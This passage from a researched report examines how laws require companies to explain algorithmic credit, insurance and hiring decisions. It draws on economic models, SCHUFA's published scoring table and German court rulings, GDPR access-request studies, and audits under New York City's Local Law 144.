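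The regulator should therefore choose inputs that reveal the disagreement. Most explanation tools are designed to describe a model's behaviour in general, but a regulator worried about racial gaps learns more from the inputs that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority, even if those inputs do little to predict repayment.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 inputs, and the simple model and the summaries used five. Each model approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The table shows how much more often each model approved non-minority applicants than minority applicants, and its average squared error in predicting repayment.

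| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a general summary regulated | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted summary regulated | About 0 | 0.1031 |

Regulating the targeted summary nearly eliminated the approval gap and raised the prediction error by about 10%. Requiring a simple model raised the error by 18% and left a larger approval gap. Regulating the targeted summary reduced the average gap in predicted repayment between the groups from about 10 percentage points to 4, but did not eliminate it.

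The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple models, because a linear formula with five inputs is cruder than most scorecards. A second test covers lending risk in an economic downturn. When Blattner and colleagues' error figures are weighted by the lender's assumed priorities, the lender does slightly better with its own simple model (0.123) than with a complex model under a targeted summary (0.131). This contradicts their statement that both sides prefer the regulated complex model to any simple one.

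The regulator in this model must also know the data well enough to work out what weights it wants, and it must receive an accurate summary. That summary describes a whole model to a regulator, so a refused applicant would not learn from it which reasons applied to her.

### Competition and full explanations

Even true explanations can have unwelcome effects on a market. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, imagine two firms that sell a product based on AI, such as loans. Leaving out a constant, a customer's benefit from buying is

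θq − P − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer values quality, and P is the price. The depth of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 to 1, so a lender that explains six of eight factors has a higher ξ than one that explains two. The variable d measures how badly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer, and t measures how much customers mind a poor fit. In the model, explanations cost nothing to produce, do not make the AI less accurate, and are always true.

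Every customer would want the deepest explanation possible if prices and quality stayed the same, but firms adjust both. When two competing firms explain decisions differently, each can attract the customers who prefer its way of explaining. If both must explain everything, they lose that difference and have to compete harder on price. Their profits fall, in some cases so far that they would leave the market.

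Without regulation, two firms that compete mainly through different styles of explanation both choose a depth of 1 − 1/(36βt), where 1 is a full explanation, β reflects the cost of quality, and t reflects how much customers care about the explanation. If βt is 1, the depth is about 97%. The firms stop short of a full explanation even though it would cost them nothing more, but they come closer to it as t rises.

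In the 2022 version, the harm came from requiring full explanations; a mandate set at the best depth was at least as good for society as a voluntary standard. In the version published in *Marketing Science*, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) focus on consumers' benefit and conclude that flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. Malik's explanation, in Davis's *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, is that firms that explain less may offer better products.

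The model is of little use for understanding refusals, because every customer in it buys from one of the two firms. It leaves out the people lawmakers created refusal notices for, and the value of an explanation to someone who needs to correct a credit file or prove discrimination. It may support limiting a notice to a few reasons, but it doesn't support tolerating false reasons, because it doesn't include any.

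### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make a more basic objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In an adversarial context, the parties giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests, as when a bank refuses a loan to someone who may challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, for example when developers look for faults in their own model.

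In their view, an explanation has to be true to serve its purpose, but a complex model generally has no single true reason for its output. A company can therefore use the choices of model, method and comparison group described earlier to pick a plausible explanation that suits it without lying outright, and an outsider cannot show that another explanation is more correct.

They give examples of this freedom. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In a breast cancer dataset, they compared SHAP explanations of a model that was right 96% of the time with those of a model trained on random answers, and the two were hard to tell apart. Huang and Hooker warn that companies can also make explanation tools produce misleading explanations of a model.

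They argue that sending in an examiner to check the explanations does not solve the problem. She can check them only if she can run the model on cases of her choice, and if she can do that, she would do better to test the model itself for discrimination instead.

There seems to be no direct published reply to this argument, but it has weak points. Even if a model's decision has no single true reason, some reasons are still false. If a notice lists recent inquiries as a reason and the model never used them, the notice is wrong whichever explanation method the lender prefers. The faults alleged against Earnest were largely of this kind, and an examiner could find them by comparing notices with the model's inputs.

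The law could also set the explanation method and the comparison group in advance, leaving the company fewer choices. The US commentary does this loosely by listing two methods. The company would still choose the model, so it would keep some influence over the reasons.

Blattner and colleagues provide the best evidence that a simplified explanation can work between opponents. Their regulator and lender want different things, but the regulator still benefits from a five-input summary because the regulator chooses the inputs and sets the limits. Bordt and colleagues' position is closer to this than it first appears, because they concede that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods and care mainly that the examiner designs them. Both papers therefore suggest that the company should not choose the method.

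Testing the model directly also cannot replace explaining a decision to the person it affects. An examiner might find that a model treats men and women equally, while an applicant never learns that the lender refused her because of a debt she had already repaid. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) similarly distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which is for the people the system evaluates.

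In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about regulation, concluding from an experiment in policy design that practical and effective rules are attainable. Such rules could still leave the conflict of interest in place if the company alone chooses how to comply.

Bordt and colleagues suggest that if lawmakers insist on strong explanations, companies will have to use interpretable models. They expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but they know of no research that tests this when the parties have opposing interests.

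### Negligence and the need to understand a model

Liability gives a stronger reason for faithful explanations when the person who relies on the model is also legally responsible for its mistakes. A doctor who follows a model's wrong diagnosis may face a malpractice claim under contract law or tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. In Germany and the United States, the claim depends mainly on whether the doctor met the professional standard of care.

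An explanation can help a doctor notice that a model has relied on something irrelevant. If two models are equally accurate, choosing the one that nobody can explain is therefore hard to justify. If the opaque model is more accurate, the doctor has to weigh its additional correct diagnoses against the mistakes an explanation would help catch.

As models improve, a doctor could also be negligent for failing to use one. A court would have less reason to expect a doctor to use a model whose advice the doctor could not question, unless the model had an exceptional record. A doctor who uses a model still has to exercise judgment, and should not be liable for overriding the model on sound professional grounds, even if it turns out to have been right.

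Company directors have a similar reason to want explanations when they use a model to value a business they might buy. The business judgment rule generally protects directors from liability for decisions that turn out badly, but only if they informed themselves properly first. Relying on a valuation that none of them can explain may not meet that condition. Mergers are expensive and often fail, so directors particularly need to notice when a model's recommendation to merge is wrong.

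These arguments apply general principles of negligence and company law to a new technology, and courts may develop them differently. But a doctor or director who relies on a false explanation may be liable for the resulting mistake, and so has a reason to demand faithful explanations from the model's supplier. A lender has the same reason when it is deciding whether a model is safe to use, but much less reason when it writes to an applicant it has already refused.

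## A credit bureau that replaced its model: SCHUFA

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on more than 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It spent years defending the secrecy of its scoring formula, but in March 2026 it launched a score that people can calculate themselves from a published table.

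### The refusal in 2018

In July 2018 a woman applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%, and TeamBank refused her. The news site PPC Land reports that SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment and that she had met her mortgage commitments. Her case led the Court of Justice to rule that a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

The score came from a model called "Individual SCHUFA Scorecard TeamBank III", which SCHUFA used only for this lender's EasyCredit loans. These loans attracted riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans, so the scorecard drew on TeamBank's own record of defaults and gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. TeamBank classed a score of 85.96% as "significantly increased to high risk". When the woman asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her only general information about the types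 of data it used.

SCHUFA had some legal support for this answer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014, under an older data protection law, that the formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups were trade secrets (Blasek 2025, *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*). In June 2020 the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the state where SCHUFA is based, also decided that the company had told the woman enough, and she took the commissioner to court.

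### What the Wiesbaden court ordered

The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled in her favour on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. The court held that SCHUFA must explain how it reached this particular score, and that the commissioner must make it do so.

According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must name the types of personal data it actually used, say whether they included data about her neighbourhood, and explain why they help predict repayment. It must rank the factors from most to least influential on her score and describe how changes in her data would have altered the result. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. SCHUFA had pointed out that EasyCredit borrowers default more often in general, but that did not explain why she had scored badly.

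SCHUFA may still keep its formula secret, along with the exact weights, the interactions between factors and the make-up of its comparison groups. The woman will learn which factors SCHUFA says mattered most, but she can't recalculate the score to check the ranking.

The judges also counted SCHUFA's April 2025 announcement of a fully transparent score against it. They saw no plausible reason to keep withholding an explanation of the old score. Other companies may take this as a warning that being open about a new model makes it harder to justify keeping an old one secret.

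The court let the commissioner choose how to enforce the ruling. It also allowed an appeal, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court, but it is unclear whether anyone has filed one.

### The score simulator

SCHUFA's first attempt at openness was an online simulator, launched in October 2022. It took users through seven steps and covered 1,800 combinations of answers. Tanja Birkholz, SCHUFA's chief executive, called it a "milestone" and said it made the scoring principle understandable for the first time. Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) described "milestone" as an exaggeration because the formula was still secret.

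*Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*, from Particle.news, reports that the simulator put people in the same score class as the real model in only about 60% of cases. This is weak evidence because Particle.news is a news aggregator. But a low match rate would not be surprising, because the simulator used a few answers to approximate a model that could draw on about 250 pieces of data. Even when the simulator gave the right class, it could have based the result on different factors than the model did.

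### Adding up the new score

The new score, launched on 17 March 2026, uses twelve criteria. Each adds points independently of the others, and the total ranges from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calculates no score for minors, people with an unpaid default on file, or people about whom it has too little data.

Suppose a woman has never had a loan or defaulted on a payment. She has had a bank account for ten years and a credit card for five, and she moved house three months ago. In the past year, one bank and two online shops have asked SCHUFA about her, the shops in different months. The table shows her score, based on SCHUFA's published points, which Jäger (2026) summarises in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*.

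| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 5 years | 59 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 3 months | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
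| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Record of instalment loans | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check by a bank | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **735** |

Her score is 264 points below the maximum. The recent move accounts for 94 of those points, the lack of a mortgage for 55, and the bank's inquiry for 35. The factors have no joint effects, so Shapley values would give the same figures.

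She can also use the table to plan. If no bank asks about her for a year, she regains 35 points. She gets 6 points for her address after seven months there. But the table doesn't show whether 735 is enough for a loan, because each lender decides that for itself and may also check her income.

Some of the rules have odd effects. For credit card age, SCHUFA gives 24 points to someone without a card and none to someone with a brand-new one. A person who takes out a first card, and has had no other bank inquiries that year, therefore loses 59 points: 24 for the card's age and 35 for the inquiry. A year later the inquiry no longer counts, but the card's age is worth only 23 points, one fewer than having no card.

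Timing can matter even more. SCHUFA counts several applications for accounts or cards within 28 days as one, which leaves the applicant with 82 points. If she spreads three applications over three months, she gets no points. Blasek questions this difference and asks whether people are moving from one black box to another when SCHUFA justifies its points with its own statistics. The published table shows how the points add up but does not include the data behind them.

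Publishing the table lets outsiders check claims about the score. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in its old bank score to about 20%. The new figure is consistent with the table, where the two criteria that include inquiries carry up to 216 of the 999 points, or 22%. Huertas, writing for a law firm's clients, lists the consumer's age and number of credit cards among the twelve criteria, but neither is in the table.

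### Complaints about the new score

In June 2026 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) reviewed complaints that people had brought to consumer advice centres between March and May. Its review, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), draws on detailed accounts of especially striking cases, so the federation warns that the review cannot show how common these problems are.

One man had more than €300,000 in accessible funds and no debts, but a score of only 695. The twelve criteria do not include savings. The published table allows at most 877 points for someone who has never had a credit card, an instalment loan or a mortgage, so this man must have lost points on other criteria as well, perhaps for a recent move or several inquiries. Other people objected to losing points when they switched to a cheaper provider. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances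 of being young as a risk.

These are mostly objections to what SCHUFA counts, and people can make them more precisely now that they can see the points. Other complaints concern the explanations. Some people's ratings fell when SCHUFA switched systems, even though their finances had not changed, and they could not find out why. The new table alone is not enough to explain the drop, because that would also require the old formula.

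People also had trouble correcting their data. SCHUFA told one man it would correct the length of time at his address only if he supplied an official certificate, which he had to pay for. Under SCHUFA's rules, someone who has lived at an address for ten years loses 63 points if the file wrongly shows a move within the past seven months.

SCHUFA has answered some of these criticisms. It says that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent", according to Jäger, and that young people's scores can improve quickly. vzbv notes that SCHUFA also says it is working on the treatment of people who switch contracts.

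### Is the simpler score as accurate?

SCHUFA says the new score still predicts defaults well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this, as Huertas reports. There seems to be no public comparison of the two scores' error rates, so outsiders have to rely on the company's claim.

SCHUFA has said that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. These figures show how often the two scores agree, but do not show which is right when they differ. In a population of 68 million, 8% would be more than five million people with a worse rating.

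Lenders' behaviour is some indirect evidence that the new score is not much less accurate than the old one. About two-thirds of SCHUFA's largest customers had agreed to switch before the public launch, according to a newspaper report republished by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies. Lenders lose money when a score misses bad risks, so they would probably have resisted a much less accurate one. This evidence is limited because lenders can add their own data on income and spending, which may make up for what the new score leaves out, and because SCHUFA is mainly owned by German banks.

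### Which score does the lender see?

SCHUFA advertises that consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time. Previously, consumers received a "basic score" that companies did not use, while SCHUFA sold six other scores to different industries. But when the new score launched, only about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched. SCHUFA aimed to reach half by the end of 2026, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Banks need approval from their supervisors before they can switch.

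On 30 September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA offers further models besides the published score and the old industry scores. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that some are more complex and one is specifically for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get the additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA denies that this makes it less transparent than it claims. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argues that the extra scores damage the trust SCHUFA had begun to win.

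The criticism is serious because the refusal in the Wiesbaden case came from this kind of specialised score. If a lender uses such a scorecard today, an applicant can add up her twelve criteria correctly and still not learn why the lender refused her, and she may reach the wrong conclusion. SCHUFA says the older industry scores can use date of birth, but the new score does not. Two people with 735 points could therefore get different industry scores because of their ages, and neither could tell this from the published table.

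Applicants can still ask for an explanation of the score the lender used. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, they have to show that the lender relied heavily on it, which is difficult when the lender's process is hidden. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice made this easier by accepting that a refusal soon after SCHUFA sent a score can be enough evidence, according to Pfitzer (2026) in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*.

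In one of these cases, a man had received a table of every score SCHUFA had sent out about him in the previous year. For inquiries by the same bank, his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice agreed that explanations must be understandable but sent his case and three others back to Dresden for a new hearing. SCHUFA is replacing its old model, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated for that reason, because she thinks they set a dangerous course for future scoring.

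### How far the law caused the change

SCHUFA says it introduced the new score because its previous scores dated from 2016, people now take out more small loans and use more comparison sites, and they want control over their data. It does not mention the courts among its reasons. It dates the start of its reforms to 2022, before the Court of Justice's first ruling in December 2023. According to Blasek, it also says that a 2018 report by an expert council on consumer policy inspired the reforms.

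This chronology doesn't rule out legal pressure. The Wiesbaden court had referred the woman's case to the Court of Justice in October 2021, so SCHUFA already knew it might lose when it produced the simulator in 2022. The simulator left the formula secret. SCHUFA announced the calculable score in April 2025, two months after the Court of Justice ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Companies could already test the score that April, so the project must have started before that ruling, but the 2023 ruling may well have shaped it. The German government had also proposed stricter disclosure rules in February 2024.

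Damages may have added to the pressure on SCHUFA. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose automated SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance. If one in a thousand people in SCHUFA's files won the same amount, SCHUFA would owe €68 million.

The law probably made it too risky for SCHUFA to keep giving its standard answers, but neither the Court of Justice nor the Wiesbaden court required it to publish a formula. SCHUFA went further than it had to, perhaps partly to save money. It handles about 320,000 inquiries a day, and publishing one table is cheaper than explaining a complicated model individually to everyone who asks.

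### Section 37a

Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has also had a specific duty to disclose what most influences its score (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*). The duty comes from section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. Germany adopted this section along with its rules implementing the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, and vzbv describes it as the first comprehensive legal basis for credit scoring in Germany. It sets requirements for transparency and the data companies may use, while individuals still enforce their rights under the GDPR.

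Blasek explains that the government's 2024 draft law, which lapsed when the governing coalition broke up, would have given credit bureaus the authorisation for scoring that they needed under Article 22 of the GDPR after the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling. In return, a bureau would have had to tell people which of their data it had used, how much weight it gave the most influential criteria, what the score meant and who had received it. The duty to disclose weights would have gone beyond the Wiesbaden judgment, which requires a ranking but lets SCHUFA keep the exact weights secret.

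SCHUFA already discloses all the weights in its published score, so section 37a should matter most for the older and specialised scores that lenders still buy. In its June review, vzbv asked whether the new rules would reliably cover every external credit score, and what lawmakers would do if the rules did not.

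## What surveys, audits and access requests show about companies

SCHUFA published its scoring table after years in court, and few other companies have faced that much pressure. Researchers have sent other companies GDPR requests about automated decisions and recorded the replies. In New York City, researchers have searched employers' websites for documents that a local law requires. None of these studies compared a company's answer with its model, so they measure how much companies disclose, not whether what they disclose is true.

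### Asking insurers how they set a price

Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, recruited customers of 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer sent one insurer the same short letter in the local language. Citing Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the customers asked for an explanation, as a formula or in words, of how the insurer had set their premium. They did not mention the research. The insurers in the study held 90–95% of the market in Sweden but less than half in the Netherlands and in Poland.

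Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factor behind the price. Another 17 named some factors, most often the customer's address, but did not explain the reasoning behind them. One of these 17 did list the exact discounts it had applied. Only four insurers explained how any factor affected the price. One, for example, wrote that it charges less in neighbourhoods with few burglaries.

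A Swedish insurer gave a fairly typical reply. It said it considered where the customer lived, their household size, age and past claims, and how long they had been insured with the company. It would not disclose its formulas, which it called critical business information, and said it had no obligation to.

Some insurers argued that they had not made an automated decision. A Finnish company said a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said an employee made the final decision, and a Polish company said automation only played a supporting role. These statements may be true, but the customers had no way to check them. A Danish insurer also denied making automated decisions, but gave one of the fuller explanations.

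Dexe and colleagues thought that only three of the 26 had clearly broken the GDPR, all by replying too late or not at all. The legality of vague replies was harder to judge, because the price of home insurance may not affect people enough to fall under Article 22, and the language versions of Article 15 seem to differ on whether the duty to explain applies only to Article 22 decisions.

Model complexity was probably not the main obstacle. Earlier research by some of the same authors had found that insurers were not yet using AI extensively. An insurer that sets prices with conventional statistics could describe its method if it wanted to, so better explanation software would probably have done little to improve these letters.

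Because Dexe and colleagues had one customer per insurer, they could not test whether an insurer treats all its customers alike. In Germany, two customers of the same household insurer sent it identically worded requests in 2021 and got different answers. One received a list of factors, while the other learned that the insurer multiplies a risk charge for the area by the size of the home, subtracts discounts and adds tax. Another German insurer told its customer how much weight it gave individual factors, which suggests that its competitors could have done the same.

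### Asking a hundred organisations about AI

Wulf and Seizov (2022), in *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, sent requests to 100 companies and public bodies that they or their colleagues already dealt with, asking how each used AI and automated decisions on their data. Only 46 wrote a reply tailored to the question. Another 22 sent a standard GDPR response, and 32 copied or referred to their privacy policy. Most answered after one message, but 15 took four to eight.

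Wulf and Seizov judged that 57 of the replies were clear and informative enough to satisfy the GDPR. That judgment seems generous, because only 18 replies fully addressed the organisation's use of AI, while 45 addressed it incompletely and six were opaque. The other 31 organisations said they made no automated decisions. Even if all 31 were right, only 49 organisations had answered the question completely, which is fewer than the 57 whose replies were judged sufficient.

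One online shop replied that third-party cookies were its only automated processing, but its privacy policy mentioned two other uses.

Companies may also have little practice at answering questions about how they process people's data. Wulf and Seizov surveyed 835 people in Britain, and only about 10% had ever asked a company this. 77% had never felt the need to, and 13% did not know they could. Yet 96% wanted a human to review automated decisions in at least some circumstances.

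All these requests predate the Court of Justice's February 2025 ruling on the right to an explanation. No similar test seems to have been published since, so companies may now disclose more than these figures suggest.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not require employers to tell candidates why they were rejected, and it does not ban a tool that does badly in its audit.

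The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8, which is the warning level US agencies use in hiring. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in late 2023. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers, counting two reports that employers supplied later, and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

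These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it uses the tool. An employer without a public notice may be breaking the law, but it may also have no such tool, use one only as a minor factor, or email its notice to people after they apply.

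Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When they and Consumer Reports contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the law does not necessarily cover such software.

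The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue's hiring software that probably shared some results. An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor gave invented applicants random scores, which could not show how the tool treats real people.

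Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose an employer knows that n applicants belong to a group and that the tool selected s of them, while another x applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the example above included 100 known women, of whom the tool selected 40, and 50 applicants of unknown sex. If those 50 were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing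 applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the applicants whose sex and race were known, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers may also choose not to publish bad results, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry had told Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios for two groups, but could not find out why.

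But employers do disclose some bad results. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

### An audit of the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It received very few, and a rejected candidate who has never seen a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

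In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

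The size of that difference suggests that the department could have found more violations just by reading the documents more carefully. It was supposed to use its own enforcement workbook and consult the city's technology office, but it did neither. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to assume that little enforcement means low risk.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission and now has more money and staff. But the warning is about the department's enforcement in general, and it is too early to say whether hiring tools will be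 a priority.

### Who uses explanations inside companies

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 financial firms in 2024, and 81% of those using AI said they used some method of explaining it. The most common were feature importance measures and Shapley values. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely.

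These answers are compatible, because a firm can run SHAP on a model it bought from another company without knowing how that company built it. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the uses of AI in the survey. The regulators did not test whether the explanations were right. The survey also covers uses such as fraud detection and internal processes, so it does not show how many firms use these methods to give reasons to customers.

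Explanations may mostly serve the people who build the models. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most of the explanation tools in use helped engineers find faults in their models, and few reached the people affected by the decisions. Companies now face more legal duties to explain decisions to outsiders than they did then.

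In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts meant. A compliance officer who has to turn the output into a letter will probably find it harder to understand than they did.

The people who answer customers often seem to work in a different part of the company from those who understand the model. In Wulf and Seizov's study, customer service staff wrote 37 of the replies, privacy officers 31 and lawyers eight. The other 24 came from people whose role was unknown or did not fit these categories. This may help explain why so many replies repeated the privacy policy, since a customer service employee can easily copy a policy but may have no access to the model or to anyone who understands it.

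### The market for compliance products

A company that can't explain its own decisions can buy help. In credit, a lender can buy a model that produces reasons for its results, such as Equifax's NeuroDecision, or software that explains the lender's own model, such as the products FinRegLab tested.

Local Law 144 also created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors and 22 suppliers of hiring tools in the reports they collected. Three auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

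Some sellers claimed much more than their evidence supported. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when the audit lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Another audit used only test data and showed every result in green.

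The legally responsible employer may be unable to check such claims. Most employers rent their hiring tools from a supplier, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the supplier's system and training data. An employer that wants a reliable audit therefore depends on the supplier, which has the most to lose from a bad result.

### Whether the law changed behaviour

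It is difficult to tell from these studies how much of what companies do is due to the law. Most describe a single point in time and don't compare companies that have a legal duty with similar companies that don't. Engineers would want to find faults in their models even if no law required explanations, so regulation can't account for all of the 81% in the British survey.

*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared major online services' responses to data access requests in 2018 and 2023, and found that Amazon and Apple had left out some data in their earlier replies. The companies may have improved because they feared fines or because they had built better systems for retrieving data. The study concerned access to personal data in general, which is easier to provide than an explanation of a decision.

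There is better evidence that Local Law 144 made some employers avoid hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped or held back from using them, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law is very likely the cause, because the same company behaves differently where it applies and gives it as the reason. But the company dropped the tool in the city instead of disclosing how it worked. Nobody knows how many other employers have done this, since they leave no documents for researchers to find.

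The clearest case of a legal duty changing how companies produce explanations is still that of the car lenders the CFPB examined. They had been under the duty for years but began validating their reasons only after examiners told them to, so the change seems to have come from direct supervision rather than from the duty alone.

### Symbolic compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory that could explain much of this behaviour. When a law is vague, companies respond with visible measures, such as a written policy or a complaints procedure. Lawyers and consultants recommend these measures to other companies until they become standard. Judges then treat the measures as evidence that a company obeys the law, without checking whether they work, so companies help to decide what the law requires of them.

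In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested the last step using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' anti-discrimination measures without examining whether the measures were adequate. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later argued that the same thing was happening in privacy law, where companies could point to policies, assessments and software from compliance vendors while doing little to protect people's data.

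Parts of Edelman's theory fit the evidence on explanations well. A company that answers a specific question with its privacy policy has a document to show a regulator but has told the customer almost nothing. An audit based on random scores is even less informative. New York City's department also acted much as the theory would predict when it reviewed 32 companies' audits and objected to only one.

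But Edelman's theory predicts that companies will adopt visible measures, and most of the New York employers in the study published nothing. A symbolic measure is attractive to a company only if it is safer than publishing nothing. These employers could avoid the law by deciding that it did not cover them, and publishing an audit could expose them to a lawsuit.

European courts and regulators have also been less deferential than the theory suggests. In the cases described earlier, the Berlin data protection authority and the Wiesbaden court both rejected standard answers. Even in New York, the department's mistake looks more like carelessness than a decision that the audits were good enough, and another public body exposed it.

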